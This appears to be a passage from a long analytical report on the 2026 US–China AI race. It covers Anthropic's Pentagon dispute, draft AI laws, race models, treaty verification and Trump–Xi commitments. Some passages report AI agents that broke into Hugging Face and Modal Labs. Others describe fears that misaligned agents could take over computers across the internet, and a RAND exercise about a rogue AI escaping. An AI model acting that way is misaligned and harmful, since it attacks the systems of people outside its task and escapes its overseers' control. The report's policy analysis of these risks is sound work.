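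On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, so the government had won the right to exclude Anthropic under one law but lost under the other.

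Supporters of the two sides disagree about which precedent would be worse. Anthropic argues that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that armed forces can't plan operations if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

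The government failed to make Anthropic do what it had refused to do. Anthropic kept both bans, and the government punished it instead of compelling it to supply Claude. The Pentagon could do without the company because it had many other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out at the February meeting. In September, it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Competition among the labs therefore gave the government some of its power over them. If it merged them all into one project, it could no longer respond to a refusal by going elsewhere.

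The government was also divided. The court's order cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite the commerce secretary's comments (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The NSA's interest in Mythos shows why excluding a lab has a downside for the government. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. Anthropic's two bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. But a supplied model doesn't improve by itself, and an agency that wants a better one has to come back to the company, so a lab's power over a government comes mostly from the models it hasn't yet supplied.

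### Promises, bills and a request

For most of 2026, the White House chose not to impose rules on AI companies. Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the White House told Congress in its March plan for legislation not to create a new regulator. In June, Trump signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. The government's testing centre, CAISI, had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson thought was less than a senior researcher at a top lab might earn.

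On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) The accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company breaks its commitments, which are still not legally binding.

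Three proposals before Congress would go further, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
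| **SAFE AI Act** (a draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three proposals was law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. The act's limits on growth would let a government choose its country's speed, as players do in the RAND race model. The other two proposals are closer to a veto over finished products. A company forbidden to release a model could still use it to build the next one.

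Without such a law, officials have to ask companies to cooperate. In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

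The request fits Fischer and colleagues' 2021 judgement that secrecy orders would be of little use for AI. The companies also knew about the weaknesses before the government did. An agency that relies on labs to report their discoveries can't easily tell whether they have reported them all.

### China's hold over its companies

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and since 2023 companies have needed official approval before offering many AI chatbots to the public. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Chinese courts would be very unlikely to protect a Chinese company that refused a military contract as publicly as Anthropic did.

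On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for exporting open-source technology. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, before the list is final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

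These controls would give Beijing more say over who gets Chinese AI, but little over how fast labs build it. They could also limit the free release of Chinese models, though the exemptions suggest the government doesn't want to end it.

A government can also have the power to stop a company without deciding what the company aims for. Some Chinese companies want to build AI that improves itself, although AGI is not the Chinese government's guiding aim. Chinese leaders could probably direct their labs to race to superintelligence more easily than US leaders could direct theirs, but there is little sign that they have decided to do so.

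### Who is driving the race?

Governments limited what AI companies could buy or sell, but Washington largely let the companies set their own pace. This partly supports the view that states direct the race and companies carry it out. American limits on chip sales and China's export controls affect what every lab can do, whether or not it agrees. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can also make refusal expensive. Anthropic told the court that restoring all the measures against it would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

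Another view is that companies use the rivalry between countries to get the policies they want. In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned that talk of a race could start one. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three colleagues, examines the companies' role, and its subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US-China "AI race". Two examples suggest that companies do use the rivalry this way. Leading the Future, a political group supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $125 million in a year. Ferguson reports that it argued AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

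Trump used the same argument in May when he postponed an earlier version of the June order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico attributed the delay to opposition from his former AI adviser David Sacks, so the argument may have come from inside the government as well as from companies.

But companies don't always get what they want. Anthropic also presents itself as a defender of America's lead, but this did not protect it from the Pentagon. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and supported strong controls on chip exports. An advertising campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws also failed. By June 2026, state legislators had introduced about 370 AI measures that year, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. Even if companies exaggerate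 the Chinese threat for their own benefit, part of it may be real.

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races happening at once. One is among about five companies, or at most a dozen, of which perhaps only two matter. The other is between the United States and China. He recommends a new détente, like the easing of Cold War tensions, based on AI arms control. If Washington and Beijing were less intense rivals, he argues, the top American labs would have less reason to engage in "mafia-like behavior".

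This view fits the record better than the other two because it explains how a government can punish a lab one month and ask for its help the next. But détente with China might do less to ease competition between the companies than Ferguson hopes. OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google in 2015, when few people thought of AI as a contest with China, and companies would still compete for customers after a treaty. An agreement with China would mainly help by removing the best argument against regulating the companies.

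### A race on two levels

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game" in 1988, because a government has to satisfy both other governments and its own supporters. In a two-level model of the AI race, companies would choose how fast and how carefully to work, and governments would set rules for the companies in their own country. The model would also need different levels of enmity, since two American labs may fear each other less than they fear a Chinese one.

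The 2013 team model with public information can show why this matters. Suppose the leading American lab has a capability of 0.9. Enmity is 0.5 between American labs and 1 between American and Chinese labs. In one version, a second American lab has 0.8 and the best Chinese lab has 0.5. In the other, these two capabilities are reversed. The leader has to choose a safety level low enough to discourage both rivals from overtaking. The US government can then set a minimum safety level, which applies only to American labs:

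| American minimum | Closest rival is American | Closest rival is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | American leader wins; 80% risk of disaster | American leader wins; 90% risk |
| **0.4** | American leader wins; 60% risk | Chinese lab wins; just over 70% risk |
| **0.5** | Chinese lab wins; just over 90% risk | Chinese lab wins; just over 60% risk |

When the closest rival is American, a minimum of 0.4 makes the race safer without letting China win. It has the same effect as merging the two American labs, but the government doesn't have to take over either of them. When the closest rival is Chinese, the same rule makes the United States lose the race. Companies that say regulation would let China win are therefore right only when the closest rival is Chinese. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, which suggests that the closest rival is usually American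 too.

A voluntary minimum of 0.4 would not hold in this example. If the leader kept to it, the second American lab could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to that lab, while losing would be worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The leader would have to return to 0.2 to stay ahead. So a voluntary accord can have the same effect as a law only if a company that breaks it loses enough in some other way.

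The model would also have to let companies influence the rules and give each government a different degree of control over its labs. A US rule would have little effect if the government couldn't enforce it, while the Chinese government might be able to slow its labs without passing a law.

Finally, governments would have to choose their rules without knowing exactly what the labs can do. When the closest rival is American, raising the minimum from 0.4 to 0.5 lets the Chinese lab win and increases the risk of disaster from 60 to just over 90 percent. To avoid that mistake, a government would need accurate estimates of both countries' capabilities, and it gets many of its estimates from its own companies. A company that wanted weaker rules would have a reason to say that China was close behind.

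## 2025–2026: Agreement among a few states or among many firms

If governments can control their labs, slowing the race takes an agreement between two governments rather than among a dozen companies. Bostrom expected restraint to be harder in large groups of competitors, and most small races are also safer in the 2013 team model. But two governments may fear each other much more than two companies do, and nobody can force either government to keep the agreement.

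### Two states in the 2013 formulas

With a maximum capability µ of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster at different levels of enmity, e:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| **Two states, e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **Two states, e = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Enmity at which two states match the five teams** | 1.25 | 1.4 | About 1 |

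The figures of 1.25 and 1.4 exceed the model's original limit of 1. With public information, two states are almost as dangerous as the five teams once their enmity reaches 1.

With no information, risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of players. Replacing five labs with two states therefore makes the race safer unless enmity rises to at least 2.5 times its earlier level. For example, five labs with an enmity of 0.3 and two states with an enmity of 0.75 both face a risk of 0.33.

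Fewer players are safer if they are about as hostile as the ones they replace. At an enmity of 0.5, going from five players to two lowers the risk by at least 17 percentage points. If enmity also doubles, the risk falls by at most 10 points.

### How much a cheat gains

Those risks are for players who have no agreement. The same model can show how tempting it would be to break one. Suppose that every player promises complete safety, nobody knows anyone's capability, and a cheat's rivals don't find out until the race is over. Each player's expected payoff is then:

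| | No agreement | Everyone keeps the agreement | Player cheats alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| **Two states, e = 0.5** | 0.75 | 0.75 | No gain |
| **Two states, e = 1** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A state with an enmity of 1 does best by secretly lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.82. This raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent, which makes up for the 18 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins. One of the five teams would lower its safety to 0.85 and gain about half as much. Each hostile state therefore has a stronger motive to cheat than each team. Two moderately hostile states don't need an agreement, because complete safety is already the best choice for both.

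An agreement among five companies has more ways to fail than one between two states. If each player has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, both states will keep theirs 81 percent of the time, but all five companies will do so only 59 percent of the time. Much depends on whether the players can detect and punish cheating, which they can't do in this model.

### Catching and punishing a cheat

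Companies and states have different means of holding each other to a promise:

| | Companies in one country | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal obstacles** | Antitrust law may forbid a joint pause | None between the states, but each needs the power to bind its labs |
| **Checking** | Outside evaluators can work inside the labs | Satellites, spies and, if both agree, inspectors |
| **Punishment** | The government can fine or close a lab | Each state can retaliate or start racing again |
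| **Newcomers** | Investors can fund another lab | A third country can start a project |

A company that keeps its promise while a competitor cheats has little recourse, because courts don't enforce agreements that break antitrust law. A pause also gives impatient researchers a reason to leave and raise money for a new lab. A government could solve both problems with a law that covers every current and future developer in the country.

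A state needs no one's permission to punish another state that breaks an agreement. It can stop selling chips, impose tariffs or, as advocates of MAIM propose, sabotage an AI project. But the other state can retaliate, which a company facing a fine can't do. A treaty also reduces the number of players to two only if both governments control their labs. The US government couldn't make Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, so a Chinese negotiator might reasonably doubt that it could make five companies slow down.

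### The reasons to race as reasons to agree

Katzke and Futerman argue that if countries believe AI will give them a decisive military advantage, they have a reason to agree not to race as well as a reason to race, because that belief makes a race more likely to end in war or loss of control. As the argument for racing gets stronger, so does both countries' reason to avoid a race.

They illustrate this with a payoff table. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their argument works only if the country that races gets it.) Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. The expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so holding back is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

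Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence. Katzke and Futerman add that inspections might matter most at first, since trust would grow as each country saw the other keep its word. They also doubt that a treaty would need enforcement such as airstrikes on rogue data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to carry out such strikes. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of a war might be enough if leaders understood how dangerous a race was.

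Much of this depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each country would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would not race. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty because he expected a country that cheated to win everything.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, also think a large prize makes agreement harder. They name two conditions for keeping the temptation to cheat low enough for an agreement: nobody can hold a secret lead for long, and such a lead doesn't bring a large advantage. They would expect no agreement if the first country to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries. Katzke and Futerman assume almost exactly that, but conclude that agreement is possible.

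The two pairs of researchers disagree about what the winner gets. A decisive advantage is worth little to a government that expects to lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, but a great deal to one that expects neither. The argument that the reasons to race are reasons to agree should therefore persuade leaders who fear misalignment, but it will have much less effect on those who think their own scientists can handle it.

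### What inspectors could look for

Arms control agreements are rare even when both sides would save money. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Vaynman, who argue that inspectors need to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. If no level of access meets both requirements, the countries keep arming.

According to Vaynman and Volpe, this problem is worst when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and when the technology is part of everything a country does. They say AI is in this "dead zone" for arms control, and they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but one who examined an AI model's code, training data and uses could learn military and commercial secrets from across the economy.

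Katzke and Futerman use the same theory and agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. But they think a treaty on superintelligence could work, because building it would require data centres large enough to show up in satellite images, and no economy depends on it yet. Countries could protect their secrets by keeping the largest training centres separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could detect what satellites miss. All this would become harder if developers learned to build superintelligence with much less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites.

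By 2026, the labs were most worried about AI systems that do AI research. Satellites can show inspectors a data centre, but not whether the AI inside it is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. To enforce a limit on automated research, inspectors would have to know what the computers were doing, which raises the problem of the dead zone again.

### An off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urge governments to prepare for a halt to advanced AI development before they agree on one. They call the necessary laws, institutions and technical tools an "Off Switch". Governments would monitor specialised chips, learn to detect forbidden work and plan for emergencies. If they later decided to halt development, they could impose a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers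 were confident that work could continue safely, which might take decades.

Barnett and Scher compare this with three other futures and rate the risks of each:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off switch and halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Little regulation** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
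| **Threats of sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They based these ratings on their own judgement and assumed that countries would keep to a halt. But they also describe how a government could start down another path and change course. A government running a national project might discover that its plan was too dangerous. Two countries that kept sabotaging each other might prefer to promise not to attack each other, share the benefits of AI and let inspectors in. Light regulation could reduce the race between companies while governments prepared something stronger.

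The off switch has a political advantage over a treaty that starts with a halt, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree that governments should be able to stop AI development if they ever want to. However, a rival might see preparations to monitor its chips as preparations to restrict them.

### The case against a treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an agreement in order to break it. They expect that American courts would make the United States comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers didn't. They also argue that any delay would help China because it is behind, and that inspectors would have nothing to count because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny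 China chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing.

Dodge and Hochberg's main precedents are Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which both broke arms agreements. But Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other countries knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspectors would not have helped. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that, for AI, a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than verification.

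The argument about counting works well against a treaty that limits how people use AI, but less well against one that limits the computers behind it. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan relies on governments knowing where the chips are, though they concede that existing export controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling would be a problem for inspectors too, although a leading project's power supply would be harder to hide than a shipment.

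How much a country could gain by cheating also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose China is seven months behind, both countries agree to halve their pace, and China secretly carries on at full speed. It gains half a month's progress on the United States every month, so inspectors have 14 months to detect the cheating before China catches up. But if China secretly used AI systems as researchers and worked at ten times the normal pace, it would catch up in about three weeks. A treaty is therefore much safer to sign before AI can do most AI research, and Amodei thought this had begun by the summer of 2026.

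### A cartel and its outsiders

Even a reliable agreement between the United States and China would leave out private companies, which may influence how people use AI as much as states do, and other countries with significant AI capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe think this is a good reason to look beyond the two governments. They also do not expect the United States to impose rules by itself, since its chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models.

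One proposal is for an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies. Its members would mark their military AI systems so that inspectors could recognise them, run them on separate hardware or isolated networks, and design them so that people could understand their decisions. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, attaches conditions to nuclear sales. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

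Vaynman and Volpe use rockets to show how policy can separate two technologies. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space launchers stayed above ground. Outsiders could then easily tell the two apart.

This cartel would make weapons easier to see, but it wouldn't slow the race to AGI. The cartel's rules would not have applied to the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not military systems. A cartel might also protect its members from competition. That would suit the leading companies, and it would make the race safer if newcomers were the most reckless players.

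In the 2013 model with public information, a two-country agreement is most useful when everyone else is far behind. Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.9, China has 0.8 and enmity is 1. Without an agreement, the American project has a safety level of 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. If China promises not to cut corners to overtake it, the American project has to guard only against the next country. If that country has a capability of 0.3, American safety can rise to 0.6, which lowers the risk to 40 percent. If it has 0.7, American safety can rise only to 0.2, which leaves the risk at 80 percent.

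### The labs ask to slow down

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), the 1,324 signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

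A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A lab can evidently stop by itself after an accident, but the signatories were asking for a way to stop that didn't leave each lab worrying about the others.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that the United States might slow its own companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards. They argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced work to steal. This would make acting first less risky than most race models imply. But China would still gain ground if it can make much of its progress without drawing on American work.

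Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two things had changed his mind. AI was now helping to build its successors, and the accident at OpenAI had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group could take over computers across the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

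- **Evaluators inside the labs:** Each company would give outside experts the access of an employee, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limit how fast AI improves without checks. Some of this would need government help because of the law.
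- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that the industry should not be left to police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also questioned Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank severely, while an evaluator invited by a company lacks that backing.

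*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is understandable, since a limit on speed helps whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei wrote that pacing would buy time without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. But a proposal can benefit Anthropic and still make the race safer, and limits set by law would be less open to abuse than a private deal.

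Evaluators are also less useful between countries than between firms. An American organisation with full access to Anthropic could reassure OpenAI, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust its reports. A treaty would need evaluators that both governments accepted, and each government would have to let them into labs that also work for its armed forces.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the labs. It would also prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and control the pace of the most advanced work. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He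 wanted the United States to talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Public opinion was more favourable to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an autumn poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

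### Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

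Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

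The evidence for these commitments varies:

| Commitment | Meeting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Channel for reporting AI incidents** | September | A White House fact sheet |
| **Regular dialogue on AI** | September | An American announcement |
| **AI "always under human control"** | November | China's account of the talks |
| **Guardrails for AI** | November | Trump's remarks, without details |
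| **Humans involved in military decisions** | November | Bessent's remarks |

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the promise about military decisions in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that neither side has explained how the promise would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switched the system on a week earlier. To check compliance, a government would need to see inside the other side's weapons, which is a clear case of the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

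The incident channel is more modest and probably more useful. In RAND's exercise about a rogue AI, officials disagreed about how to respond because they disagreed about who was attacking. A government whose AI had escaped could use the channel to tell its rival before the rival retaliated. This would work only if the rival believed the message, and a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same one.

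None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. A bargain on speed would have to offer China something. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a deal both can accept. A slowdown could easily leave China permanently behind. If both countries halved their pace, a seven-month Chinese lag would grow to 14 months, although the gap in capability would be the same.

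The 2013 model supports Salib's point about China. When enmity is 1, the loser gets nothing whether the winner's AI works or causes a disaster, so China would gain nothing by helping the United States win safely. If enmity were 0.5 in the example with an outsider at 0.3, China would raise its expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.5 by making its promise. The United States could lower Chinese enmity by promising to share the benefits of AI, as Bostrom recommended for labs. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they could also make it more afraid of an American victory.

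### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in more countries. Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in the November speech that called for permanent human control of AI. Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

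A G20 agreement would include several of the countries that a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out. It would also need the consent of about twenty members, most of which have no leading AI lab to slow down. Those members would give up little by agreeing, and their support would do little to restrain the two leading countries. They could be more useful by hosting data centres, supplying chip-making equipment or providing inspectors whom neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

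The proposed subjects don't include the speed of AI development. But, like MIRI's off switch, disclosure and independent checks would help with any later agreement that limited it. Britain might more easily get Trump and Xi to accept them if it didn't also ask for a slowdown.
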